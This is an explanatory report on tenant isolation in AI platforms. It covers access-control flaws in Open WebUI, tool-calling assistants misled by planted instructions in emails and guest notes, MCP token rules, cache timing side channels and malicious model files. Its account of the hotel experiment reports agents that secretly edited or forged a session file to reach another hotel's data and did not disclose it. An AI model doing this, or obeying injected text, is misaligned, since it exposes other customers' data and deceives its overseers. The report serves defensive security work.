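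Open WebUI lets users keep private knowledge bases, and its main route to them correctly refused users without access. In *Open WebUI Vulnerable to IDOR*, Andrew Orr (2026) of the security company Tenable reported that the search route gave the same users the contents. (IDOR, insecure direct object reference, is another name for bypass through a user-controlled key.) The search route checked access only for collections whose names began with one of two prefixes, used for personal memories and single files. A knowledge base's collection is named with a bare random ID, so the check let it through. Several routes that write to a collection did not run this check on the collection they changed, so a user could add false documents or replace a whole knowledge base. The attacker needed an ordinary account and the knowledge base's ID. Version 0.9.5 fixed both the read and write flaws.

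Nobody can guess such an ID, but it is less secret than a password. Orr lists several places where Open WebUI displayed it, including web addresses and the sources cited in shared chats, and someone who loses access to a knowledge base may still have its ID. The advisory reproduced in Corgea's *Open WebUI vulnerable to Global Knowledge Base Enumeration via knowledge-bases Meta-Collection* also describes an internal index with the ID, name and description of every knowledge base on the installation. The check let any signed-in user search it. According to the version numbers in OSV's *Open WebUI* (2026), release 0.9.0 closed the index, but until 0.9.5 anyone who already had a knowledge base's ID could still get its documents.

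Other object checks in Open WebUI were missing or looked at the wrong object. Any user who knew the ID of a colleague's chat could read and continue it, provided both had access to the same model. Version 0.9.0 added an ownership check that returns "not found" to everyone else, according to OSV's *Open WebUI has Broken Access Control for Completions API* (2026). For saved prompts, the program checked that the caller had access to the prompt named in the request, but not that the requested history entry, which had a separate ID, belonged to that prompt. A user could name a prompt of their own and read or delete someone else's history. According to OSV's *Open WebUI Prompt history IDOR* (2026), one route to the history already made this second check, and version 0.9.6 added it to the others. That release also fixed a flaw much like Dify's file-attachment flaw. A user could attach a colleague's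 file to a chat, share the chat, and so gain the right to read or delete the file, according to *CVE-2026-54010* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

Checks on which functions a user may call have also failed. Open WebUI lets administrators give a model tools that connect to other systems, and stores those systems' keys in settings that only administrators should see. Müller's *Broken Access Control in Open WebUI* showed that ordinary members could read these settings if they had the tool's ID, which is easy to guess because Open WebUI derives it from the tool's name. A maintainer closed Müller's report the day it arrived, arguing that untrusted people should not have the right to create tools, but Müller's test user had not been given access to the tool. The maintainers reopened the report six weeks later, and version 0.8.11 contains the fix.

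Administrators can also reserve expensive models for certain groups. The main chat route enforced this restriction, but a newer route to the same providers checked only for a valid session. According to Corgea's *Open WebUI's responses passthrough endpoint lacks access control authorization*, any user could run any model at the organization's expense, though the route exposed no documents. OSV reports that version 0.9.0 fixed the flaw. According to GitLab's *Read-Only Open WebUI Users Can Modify Collaborative Documents via Socket.IO* (2026), the live-editing function for shared documents checked that a user had joined the document but not that they had permission to edit it. Users with read-only access could therefore alter the text their colleagues saw, although the save function did check for edit permission.

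### Tenant filters in vector search

A document search can apply the tenant rule before it looks for similar passages, so that it compares the buyer's question only with A's passages. It can also apply the rule afterwards and discard other tenants' matches, which worsened the answers in Arceo and Narsing's test.

Filtering out other tenants' passages after the search is easy to add to an existing system, but it works badly for small tenants. Suppose company A has 100 passages in a database, company B has 49,900, and both companies' passages fit the question equally well. The five best matches will include any of A's in only about 1 percent of searches, so A's users will nearly always get an empty result. To return five of A's passages on average, the database would have to fetch 2,500 and discard 2,495.

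The number of passages returned can also leak information. If the buyer usually gets five passages and now gets two, she can infer that other customers' documents matched her question better than the rest of A's. By changing the question, she might find out whether a competitor has papers about a particular supplier, without seeing them. (Caches that tenants share can leak similar hints, as a later section explains.) If the application itself discards other customers' passages, B's are already in its memory and can end up in an error message or log entry.

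Filtering first avoids these problems but can make search slower or less accurate. Comparing a question with 100 passages one by one takes almost no time, but with several million it is slow. Vector databases therefore usually build an index, often a network that links each passage to similar ones, and search by following the links. In a network built from everyone's documents, most of the passages linked to A's belong to other tenants. If a search may visit only A's passages, it can run out of links before it reaches the best one. Letting it pass through other tenants' passages but return only A's takes longer, because it can't return most of the passages it visits.

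The operator can instead build a separate index for each tenant. Each index needs memory and maintenance, even for customers who rarely search, and the service must still choose the right one for each request. Open WebUI kept each knowledge base in its own collection, and Orr's flaw arose because nothing checked whether the caller was allowed to access the collection named in the request.

Filtering by tenant before searching also depends on every search including the filter, and in many designs a search without it can leak other customers' data without reporting an error. If the database rejects any search that doesn't specify a tenant, developers notice the missing filter the first time they run the code.

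### Worse software or closer inspection

None of these errors is unique to AI. CIRCL lists 4,002 vulnerabilities in software of all kinds under the entry for user-controlled keys. It also lists a missing authorization check in Subscribe2, a WordPress plugin.

Open WebUI's maintainers argue that a long public list of flaws is a sign of scrutiny and a poor measure of how fragile the software is. This view serves their interests, but the dates partly support it. GCVE's *Open WebUI has Improper Authorization Control* (2026) reproduces a report that a researcher submitted in June 2024 and became public in May 2026. Corgea's *Open WebUI* describes a flaw that let any signed-in user list, read and delete everyone's files, and its test data dates from August 2024. A count of the project's flaws for 2026 therefore partly measures when the maintainers cleared a backlog. They published 19 advisories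 on September 27 and 28.

Such flaws have also become easier to find. Anyone can read the code of an open-source program, and language models can help. Orr discloses that he used AI to analyze the code and draft his report. The maintainers have also seen automated tools monitor their public code changes and report flaws that those changes had already fixed. A closed commercial service can have the same errors without a public list of them.

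But a backlog of old errors doesn't explain every flaw. The tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw in Open WebUI from version 0.9.6 up to 0.10.0. Users with read-only access to a knowledge base's files could gain the right to change or delete them, because routes that could write relied on a check for read access. Version 0.9.6 introduced this error while fixing older ones in prompt history and file attachment.

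AI platforms may also have more places where such errors can occur. An ordinary document site stores a contract mainly as a file, while an AI platform also stores its passages, their embeddings, quotations in chats and copies in monitoring records, and each form tends to have its own table and routes. Many of the flaws in Dify and Open WebUI were in a route that lacked a check its older or better-known counterpart had. But ordinary sites have exports and search functions too, and nobody has had the same reviewers spend equal time on comparable AI and non-AI programs, so the published cases cannot show that these mistakes are more common on AI platforms. They do show that a single mistake can expose more there, because the same database may hold private conversations and the keys to other companies' services.

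### Refusal, a single decision and two-tenant tests

Refusal by default means that a request fails unless a rule explicitly permits it. WeKnora's query tool did the opposite for three tables. A single list of readable tables, each with its tenant condition, would have prevented the mismatch between its two lists. Open WebUI's collection check protected names with the two prefixes and let all others through. Orr's proposed repair adds a check for names that match an existing knowledge base, but any other name would still pass. That repair alone would have left the internal index readable, because the index is not a knowledge base.

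Strict refusal takes more work because Open WebUI creates some collections on the fly for pasted text and web pages, with names computed from the text or the page's address. A strict rule could admit users to these collections only if Open WebUI also recorded who owned each one.

With a single policy decision, every route uses the same code to check whether this user, in this tenant, may do this to this object. A new route then cannot have its own weaker check, as the route to restricted models did. The shared code can check only what the route passes to it, so the route must name the history entry it will delete, not just the prompt, and must specify "write" if it is going to write. Callers should not be able to turn the check off. Open WebUI had an internal switch for skipping the check on models, and OSV reports that any signed-in user could set it in a request. An error in the shared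 code affects every route, so the database's row rule is worth keeping as an independent second check.

Automated tests can then check whether one tenant can reach another's data. The test program creates tenants A and B, stores one object of every kind for A, signs in as B and tries to read, change, delete and copy each object by its ID. It also checks that A's objects don't appear in B's lists and search results. It must confirm that A can still reach them, since a service that refuses everyone would otherwise pass. Such tests would have caught the Dify monitoring and preview flaws and both WeKnora flaws, if they covered those routes and tables. They would have missed Dify's file-attachment flaw, which involves two users in the same tenant. Testing for the prompt-history flaw requires a request that combines B's own prompt with A's history entry.

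Orr proposes tests that call Open WebUI's checking function directly with a user who should fail. These confirm that the function refuses that user, but they can't reveal that several of the routes that write data never called the function. He also suggests an integration test in which a second user sends a real query to the running program and should be refused. An operator can also generate the tests from the program's list of routes, so that a new route without a two-tenant test stops the release.

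The tests must use the same database account as the live service, because a row rule can pass every test under a restricted account and do nothing in production, where the application connects as the owner of the tables. No set of tests can cover every query that an AI agent might write for a tool like WeKnora's, so the operator needs the rule in the database itself, on every table, and the tool needs to connect through an account that cannot bypass it.

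## Assistants and connectors that act with a user's rights

The flaws in WeKnora, Dify and Open WebUI mostly came from checks that were missing or tested the wrong thing. A service can also make every check correctly and still give out the wrong customer's data when a program with broad rights is led to use them for someone who lacks them. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, and an AI assistant that calls tools can easily become one.

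### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it the right to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the place for his notes. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

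Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in that directory, because some customers might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but programmers would then have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler an extra right. Hardy traced the fault to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler had both the customer's rights and its own, with no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two.

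Hardy's remedy was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file but would have none for the billing file, so he could not direct the notes there. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. They also gave the first formal account of what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks.

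### Arguments that nobody typed

Suppose A's buyer asks an assistant to summarize a supplier's PDF. The service sends the model her question, the text of the PDF and a list of tools. The model may reply with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and arguments such as a date range. The model generates those arguments from all the text it has received, including the supplier's. If the PDF contains a request for other suppliers' prices, the model receives it in the same stream of text as the buyer's question.

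*The Stochastic Deputy*, whose design rule for tools the first section described, is a study of this problem. Three of its four authors work for Fandaqah, the Saudi company that runs the hotel-management system they tested. They call a program a stochastic deputy if it meets three conditions:

1. It holds rights over more than the current request needs, and selects which to use.
2. Nothing guarantees that the selection is correct, and identical inputs may lead to different selections.
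3. Instructions and data reach it through the same channel.

Hardy's compiler met only the first condition. It was deterministic, so a programmer could predict its behavior by reading the code. A hundred successful tests of a language model put a limit on its failure rate but can't show that failure is impossible.

### The premise behind the tenant check

Many services let a caller, meaning a logged-in person or program, name a tenant, and return that tenant's records only if the caller may access that tenant. This check is correct, but it is enough to protect data only if the caller's program code determines the tenant and an outsider who controls neither that code nor the caller's credential cannot influence it. Developers rarely state this assumption.

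The premise holds for an ordinary web page. When an employee clicks on a client's folder, the page sends that client's identifier, and an email open in another window can't change it. It fails for a model that has just read the email, because t is now part of the model's output. The outsider doesn't need to steal a credential or alter any code. The records that a misled assistant can reach on p's behalf become

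Reachable(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), taken over every t ∈ E(p)

where Rows(t) means all of t's records. For A's buyer, E(p) contains only A, so the formula adds nothing to what she could already reach. The danger grows with the number of tenants one login covers, as it does for accountants, agencies, hotel groups and support desks.

### One misled call and 12 workspaces

For example, a customs agent might prepare import papers for 12 companies, including competitors A and B. Each company has a workspace with 500 documents on the shared service, and her login gives her access to all 12. While working for A, she asks the assistant to summarize an email from a haulier and draft a reply. The email contains an instruction for the assistant to find B's price list and quote from it.

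If the search tool takes a workspace name, the model can enter "B", and the service will find B in the agent's set and return the price list. Each misled call can reach whichever of the 12 workspaces the haulier's text specifies, so 12 calls can reach all 6,000 documents. If the service instead binds the session to A before the model reads anything, the tool has no workspace field, and misled calls can search only A's 500 documents, however often the model repeats them.

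Removing the workspace field from a tool isn't enough. If the service instead filters by everything the agent's login allows, a single call searches all 12 workspaces and can return passages from several. *The Stochastic Deputy* acknowledges that its security goal permits this, since the goal requires only that every record come from somewhere in E(p). Its design also allows a tool to list the user's tenants and let the model select one, so the model is again supplying the tenant's name. To cut the reach from 12 workspaces to one, the agent has to choose the workspace herself, and the service has to keep her choice where the model can't change it.

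Binding the session does not protect A's own prices, because the haulier's email can still cause the assistant to include them in the reply. The agent may notice them before she sends it, but she has no chance to if the assistant sends replies by itself.

### The hotel experiment

The Fandaqah researchers tested whether the tool's design changed which data real models reached. In each of 373 trials across eight model configurations, a model worked on a hotel task for a user who had access to three hotels and was working in one. The researchers compared three versions of the tool. The first had a field for the hotel, and the server checked that the user had access to the hotel named there. The second had no such field and took the hotel from the session. The third kept the field but added a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's data. The researchers counted a leak whenever the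 server's log showed records from another hotel, regardless of what the model said it had done.

In some trials, the user's message asked for the same figures from another hotel, for a comparison. With the hotel field, models made the call in 26 of 41 trials. The server answered all 26 because the researchers had built it to answer any request for a hotel the user could access. Whether these were leaks is debatable, since the user was entitled to see both hotels. The researchers reply that whether a comparison is legitimate depends on authority, which neither the model nor a filter can determine from the wording of the message.

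The trials with planted instructions are closer to the haulier's email. One kind of instruction imitated an official directive but arrived in the user's own message. The other sat in a guest note that the tool returned. These are the leaks when the tool had a hotel field:

| Model | Fake directive | Guest note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
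| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small local models | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Data leaked in 46 of 132 trials. Only the guest note represents text from an outsider, and it succeeded in 9 of 66 trials, with all 9 successes on the same model. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can steer the choice of tenant, but it gives a poor estimate of how often this would happen elsewhere.

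In the 56 comparison trials, the tool had no hotel field and served no request for another hotel. Twelve agents, 11 of them Gemini agents, still got the other hotel's data. They could run commands on the test machine, where an editable file recorded the session's hotel. Seven changed that file and five wrote a new one, and none mentioned this in its answer. The live hotel service reads the user's hotels from a signed token, which an agent can't forge without the login system's private key. It refused all seven requests the researchers sent with missing, altered or forged credentials, but they did not test whether it accepts a valid one.

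The researchers also report no leaks in 108 trials that combined planted instructions with either of the other two versions of the tool, and take this as evidence that removing the field works against such attacks. But they ran those trials only on Claude and GPT-5.6, which had refused the same instructions when the field was present, and not on the models that had obeyed them. The case for removing the field therefore still rests on the logic of the design rule.

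Claude fetched the other hotel's figures in all 18 trials without the standing instruction and in none of the 18 trials with it. There were also no failures in 15 trials of the instruction with GPT-5.6, but zero failures in 33 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 10 percent.

The tenant rule can also miss a table in the queries beneath the tool, as WeKnora's did. A query might limit reservations to one hotel and then look up each guest in a register that several hotels share. In the table link that crossed tenants most often, 15.72 percent of rows pointed to another tenant's record, and every such record the researchers inspected had a name and telephone number. The researchers designed a version in which the database itself refuses unfiltered queries, but the live service still relies on a module in the application, and any code that bypasses the module can read every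 tenant's data.

### Asana's connector

Asana, which makes project-management software, launched an optional MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that customers could query their Asana data from other AI programs. It found a bug on June 4 and took the server offline from June 5 to June 17, Jessica Lyons reported for The Register. Asana told the customers who used the server about the bug on June 16, 12 days after finding it, according to Mashable's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025). It also reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025).

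Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected around 1,000 accounts. If "accounts" means companies, which Asana's statement leaves unclear, that is under 1 percent of the more than 130,000 companies that use its software. It is also unclear how much anyone saw. Asana told customers, in a notice Lyons quotes, that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information" to other users of the connector. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* makes the firmer claim that the tool leaked data for a month.

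On the published facts, the Asana incident looks like an ordinary authorization error. UpGuard (2025) reports that no outside attack caused it, and nobody has described planted text steering an assistant. In the formal account above, the misled assistant reaches a tenant that the user may access. Asana's users, however, could apparently reach organizations they had no right to access, so t was outside E(p) and a correct tenant check would have refused the request.

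Asana did not explain the coding error, so it is unclear whether the connector was a deputy in Hardy's sense. It was one if it used its own credential for every organization and trusted an organization name in the request, because people could then use rights they lacked. Either way, the fix would be the tenant rule described in the previous section. According to Asana's developer documentation, customers on its top plans can now allow or block particular MCP clients. That limits which assistants connect, but it can't correct a fault in the server.

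### What the MCP specification requires of tokens

The current MCP specification, dated July 28, 2026, builds on OAuth, a standard through which a user lets one program act for her at another without giving it her password. The program receives an access token from an authorization server, the system that handles the user's consent. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) leaves authorization optional. For MCP servers on the web that do use it, the main rules on tokens are these:

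- The client must name the MCP server it wants the token for, and must send the token with every request, though never in a web address.
- The server must check that the token was issued for it in particular, and must refuse any other.
- The server must not forward the client's token. If it calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's own authorization server.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) repeats the ban on forwarding and advises keeping tokens short-lived, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains the ban. The second service might trust a forwarded token as if the MCP server had already checked it, and its logs could record the wrong caller.

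The MCP documentation uses "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy did, for an attack on an MCP server that connects many client programs to an outside service under one fixed identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the outside service may skip its consent page the next time, even if the new request comes from an attacker's client. The attack does not require misleading a language model. To prevent it, the MCP server must ask for the user's consent separately for each client.

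None of these rules determines which of the customs agent's 12 workspaces a call may reach, because her token is valid for the server that holds all 12. The rules would probably not have helped Asana either, because its users presumably all held valid tokens for its server. A token also lists scopes, which are permissions such as reading or writing files, but Model Context Protocol warns developers not to rely on scopes unless the server also does its own checks.

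The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so that any copy of a server can process any request. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If the handle stands for a workspace, the model is again supplying the tenant. The security guidance advises developers to make handles random and tie each one to the verified user. This prevents other users from using the handle, but the server would still accept the customs agent's own handle for B during a conversation about A.

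Recording her choice of workspace in the token is safer. The authorization server could issue her a token that covers only A's workspace. Alternatively, the operator could give each workspace its own MCP server address, which the specification's address format allows. The check on a token's intended server would then stop a token for one workspace from working in another.

### Why a better filter leaves the reach unchanged

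Operators can also screen emails and documents for planted instructions before the model reads them, or train the model to ignore such instructions. Suppose the customs agent's firm receives 5,000 malicious emails a year and its filter misses one in 1,000. The firm should expect about five to get through each year, and the chance that at least one does is over 99 percent. A filter ten times better reduces the expected number to one every two years, but that email can still reach all 12 workspaces. Binding the session limits each successful email to one workspace but doesn't reduce how many succeed, so a firm has good reason to do both.

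The failure rate can also change without any decision by the operator. GPT-5.4 mini obeyed the fake directive every time in the hotel experiment, and its successors never did. An operator who switched from Claude to Gemini would have seen the failure rate rise, even with the same filter and tools.

### Support staff who serve many tenants

A support worker may deal with 200 customers in a week, but most of that work arrives as tickets, and a ticket usually comes from one customer. Opening a ticket can therefore bind the assistant's session to that customer without an extra click. The assistant can then access only that customer's data, while the worker keeps her access to all 200. Each ticket also needs a new conversation, because text planted by one customer would otherwise still be in the model's context when it starts work for the next.

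The operator should replace the worker's token at each new ticket. Under the MCP specification, a client that needs another permission should request it together with those it requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, relates this to long tasks that need more rights as they go on. If the operator represented each customer as a scope, the worker's token would grow with every ticket and might cover all 200 customers by Friday.

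Some tasks involve more than one customer. To compare three customers, a worker can select them on a screen that the model doesn't control, and the service can limit the session to those three. To find out how many customers have hit the same fault, she may need only a count, which a tool can return without showing the model any records. A search through everyone's records is harder to protect. The operator can remove the tools that send anything outside and keep emails and web pages out of that session, but the records may contain text written by strangers, as the guest note did.

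Wide access also slowed queries at Fandaqah. The live system's filter took about 1 second on a test query covering 10 hotels and about 10 seconds for 15, because the database lacked a suitable index. Such access makes misuse harder to notice too. The hotel service's log records which tables a query read but not which hotel it was limited to, so if someone with access to several hotels searches the wrong one, the log entry looks the same as for a correct search. An operator who lets staff work across many customers should log the customer and the ticket with every call.

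## Isolation between customers in caches, containers and model files

Binding an assistant's session to one customer limits which records a call can fetch. But customers of a pooled service also share resources that calls don't explicitly request, such as the inference server's memory and queue, the gateway's list of failing model servers, and the underlying operating system. Through these, one customer can learn about another or disrupt its work even when every permission check works correctly.

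The computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter standard in 1982, which they called non-interference. For a pooled service, it requires that what A observes would be the same whatever B does. Let V(a, b) stand for everything A can observe when A sends requests a and B sends requests b. That includes the text of each answer, the moment each word arrives, any errors, and the bill. The requirement is

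V(a, b) = V(a, b′) for all a, b and b′

Model answers and network delays vary randomly, so the equals sign means that A must be as likely to see any given outcome in one case as in the other.

Secrecy fails if customer A can work out from its own observations what customer B sent. Integrity fails if B's activity changes what A's answers say, and availability fails if it delays or blocks them. Permission checks prevent only some of these failures. They control whether A may open B's contract, but not whether A's answer comes sooner because B asked about a similar contract a minute earlier.

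No pooled service meets the requirement exactly, because B's requests always occupy machines that A's could have used, so the practical question is how much A can tell. Sun and Xiao (2026) measure this in *Where the Savings Go* by an attacker's advantage. If the attacker wants to know whether somebody has sent a certain text, the advantage is the probability that he answers "yes" when somebody has, minus the probability that he answers "yes" when nobody has. Guessing gives 0, and always answering correctly gives 1.

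### Conversations handed to the wrong customer

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's chats. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a case of a serving system leaking data between users. OpenAI traced the leak to an open-source library that connected ChatGPT to its cache, a Redis database. Requests from different users took turns on the same connections. If a request stopped at the wrong moment, its reply stayed in the connection, and the next user's request could pick it up. Checking permissions on each request would not have prevented this, because nobody had asked for data they weren't allowed to see. OpenAI then added a check that data returned from the cache belonged to the user who requested it.

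The server in llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on one's own computer, has an option to save a conversation's state and reload it later. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, gave two clients separate valid keys. One client saved a conversation containing a random secret, and the other asked the server to restore it. The server did so in 200 of 200 trials, because it checked that the key was valid but not who owned the conversation.

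The researchers then asked the model to continue the restored conversation, and it repeated the secret in 126 of 200 trials. The Gemma and Qwen models each did so in all 50 of their trials, Nemotron in 25 of 50 and Phi-4 in 1 of 50. An operator who tested only Phi-4 could have concluded that the server kept conversations separate, although the server had handed over the saved state in every trial.

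As in the Dify and Open WebUI flaws, an object-level check is missing, but here the unchecked object is a model's working memory instead of a document. The researchers ran the experiment on their own server with the option switched on. They also counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers reachable from the internet in July 2026, but the count doesn't show how many had the option on or served more than one customer.

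### The time that a shared cache saves

The KV cache holds the intermediate results that an inference server reuses when two prompts begin with the same tokens (words or pieces of words). The cached numbers for each token depend on that token and every token before it. The server answers sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already in the cache.

On the same llama.cpp server, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the first word of Gemma's answer arrived after 318 milliseconds if the beginning of the prompt was in the cache and after 2,998 if it was not. They repeated the test over an ordinary internet connection, with 50 prompts of each kind for each of four models, and the two sets of times never overlapped. In a simulation, random network delays of up to about 100 milliseconds made no difference, but larger ones began to make the two cases harder to tell apart. They caution against applying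 the result to servers under other loads.

B's prompts begin with the operator's standing instructions, followed by passages from B's documents. If A suspects that a supplier has promised B a certain notice period, A can send a prompt containing the suspected clause and time the answer. Cached work is reused only up to the first token that differs, so A must guess everything before the clause correctly. This requirement protects a long private document better than a form letter in which only a few details vary.

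Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt other users' prompts one token at a time in *I Know What You Asked*, using the order in which the server answered requests. SGLang, the inference program they attacked, could serve waiting requests in order of how much cached text they matched, so the attacker's correct guesses came back before the wrong ones. On a 13-billion-parameter model, they report success rates of 99 percent, counting partial recoveries, when the attacker knew the template around the user's input and 95 percent when the attacker had no prior knowledge. The attack works only while the victim's data stays in the server's memory, and each additional user and each guess uses up that memory.

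Gu and colleagues looked for shared caches at 17 commercial model providers in the second half of 2024, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. Sun and Xiao report that commercial providers now limit each cache to one organization, workspace or account. One way to do this is with a salt, a value the server mixes into the label of each cached item so that requests with different salts never match.

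A salt for each account does not separate A from B when the invented operator buys extra capacity from an outside model host through a single account. The host treats A and B as one customer, so their prompts share a cache. To separate them, the operator has to send a different salt with each tenant's requests, and the host has to accept it. Sun and Xiao found resellers in production that merged their clients' identities in this way.

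### Why hiding the saving fails

Some researchers have proposed keeping a shared cache and hiding its effect, for example by delaying the answer to a request that matched cached text until it looks like any other. Sun and Xiao show why this doesn't work on the usual inference servers. These servers never idle while requests are waiting, so skipping 70 milliseconds of work on one request lets each request queued behind it start 70 milliseconds sooner. On an otherwise idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore detect the match by timing their own later requests, even when the answer is delayed.

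Sun and Xiao tested this on vLLM, another widely used open-source inference program, while replaying recorded traffic from a real service. With the server at up to half its capacity, one attempt revealed whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an advantage of at least 0.98. Delaying only the matching request left the advantage at 0.96 to 0.99. Random delays on every response helped, but reducing the advantage to 0.1 required average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds.

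The attack confirms a guess about a text but does not by itself recover an unknown one. It also fails if another customer's request arrives during the measurement, which Sun and Xiao put at no less than 22 milliseconds on their hardware. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the chance that none arrives during a measurement of w seconds is e^(−λw). At ten requests per second, the chance is about 80 percent for the shortest possible measurement. A busy server therefore gives some protection, but an attacker can wait until traffic is low.

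Sun and Xiao also prove a limit on every defense that keeps a shared cache. In a simplified version of the argument, the provider hides the cache so well that no attacker can detect B's text with an advantage above ε. A can observe how long it waits for an answer. If that wait is never longer than M seconds, its average can differ by at most εM depending on whether B sent the text. For k other customers, the difference is at most kεM. With ε at 0.01, five other customers and a longest wait of 3 seconds, A saves at most 0.15 seconds per request on average. If ε is zero, A saves nothing, so the provider can still save computing time but cannot pass any of the benefit on to customers.

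*CachePrune* (2026) proposes a compromise in which users share cached work except for the tokens that a filter marks as sensitive. This would keep an identity number out of the shared cache, but a competitor may care about ordinary words, such as the name of a port or the length of a notice period. Sun and Xiao found that anything still shareable can be detected.

### Failures that spread through the gateway

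Tenants also share the gateway's list of failing model servers, and the first section described how one tenant's burst of traffic could push another's requests to a fallback. Gao and colleagues also found that rejected requests could do this in LiteLLM. When a tenant exceeded its own allowance, the gateway rejected the request but could still record a failure against the model server that the request named. Two rejected requests sent another tenant's requests to the fallback, although neither had reached a model server.

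This failure of availability can also become a failure of integrity. Gao and colleagues set up a vote among five participants on nine multiple-choice questions. The attacker always voted for the same option, and the other four asked a language model through the gateway. Once the attack had blocked those four, only the attacker's vote remained. The result switched to the attacker's option on all eight questions where the group had previously chosen another, including five it had answered correctly. Requiring three votes for a decision prevented this, but the group then reached no decisions.

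The researchers' fix keeps one shared record of real server faults and a separate record for each tenant of requests refused for sending too much. With 64 tenants sending requests at once, the fix raised the median number of attempts reaching the model servers from 15 to 209. Shortening the cooldown from 12 seconds to 1 also restored the other tenant's service, but it released the attacker at the same time. When they wrote the paper, the researchers had not yet reported the problem to LiteLLM's maintainers.

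### Model files that run code

A hostile program on a shared machine is a more direct threat than an attack that measures response times. Operators often isolate such programs in containers. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system restricts to part of the machine, with their own files, network address and memory limit. All containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system. If the kernel has a flaw, code in customer A's container may use it to take control of the machine, including customer B's container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel must still get past the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines.

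Containers can also escape their isolation through the software that gives them access to GPUs. In September 2024 the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit that could let a specially prepared container image access the host machine's files.

On an AI service, a hostile program may arrive as a model. Developers long distributed many models in pickle, Python's own format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. These run when someone loads the file, and they can call other functions, including ones that run commands. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a short description of them. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, has refused arbitrary pickle instructions by default since version 2.6, released in 2025. A model can also come with Python files that define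 its structure, and strangers used such files to run code on ChromaDB.

Formats meant to hold only data, such as llama.cpp's GGUF, are safer but can still include a program. Ibrahim and colleagues ran llama.cpp's GGUF reader on more than 12 million automatically generated inputs over 24 hours without a crash. But a GGUF file may also contain a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's messages for the model. The researchers cite a 2026 flaw in SGLang that could have let a malicious template run code on the server.

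Malicious code running inside an inference server can read data left over from earlier requests as well as the current one. Ibrahim and colleagues served 12 tenants one after another from the same llama.cpp process, then searched its memory and recovered prompts from 11 of them. A patch that overwrote some of the leftover data reduced its volume by 69 percent, but prompts from 11 tenants remained in memory.

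### GIFT's ownership checks on the GPU

Shi and colleagues designed GIFT for the case where an attacker already controls the serving program. To demonstrate such an attack, they used a flaw in older versions of vLLM that let an attacker run code on the server. They changed one lookup so that vLLM used the first request's cached numbers for every request. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their name, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!" Shi and colleagues call this a confused-deputy attack on the GPU, because the GPU carried out legitimate operations on the wrong person's data.

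GIFT keeps readable text away from the serving program, vLLM. The user's device encrypts each prompt with the user's key, and vLLM schedules the work without being able to read the prompt. A separate monitor program of about 5,600 lines decrypts the prompt, places it in GPU memory and records which user owns each region. Before every GPU operation, the monitor checks that the operation would not mix two users' data, and it encrypts the results with the owner's key. Tracking every GPU instruction would be far too slow, so Shi and colleagues worked out in advance how data moves through 29 common families of operations.

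In tests, GIFT reduced the number of requests served by up to 4.1 percent with vLLM and 2.3 percent with DistServe, another serving system. A second version, which puts the monitor and the GPU inside hardware that shields them from the machine's own operator, reduced requests served by up to 10.7 percent, mainly because the protected hardware encrypts traffic between processor and GPU. GIFT leaves the inference program outside this hardware, unlike the system in the NEAR AI breach, which ran its flawed inference program inside.

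Shi and colleagues exclude timing leaks, denial of service and the correctness of results from GIFT's scope, so GIFT would not stop the attacks on LiteLLM's cooldown. Its rule that each region of private data has one owner should prevent customer A's request from reading numbers computed for customer B, so an operator who adopts GIFT presumably gives up cache sharing between customers. Shi and colleagues do not list such sharing among the features switched on in their tests, so the overhead they measured probably leaves out the effect of losing it.

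### Three platforms in 2024

In 2024, Wiz researchers uploaded a pickle model containing hostile code to Hugging Face's service for running models on request. The code ran in a container, obtained the machine's credentials from the cloud's internal address, and used them to gain rights in the cluster, the group of machines running the containers. Those rights could have given the researchers access to other customers' private models.

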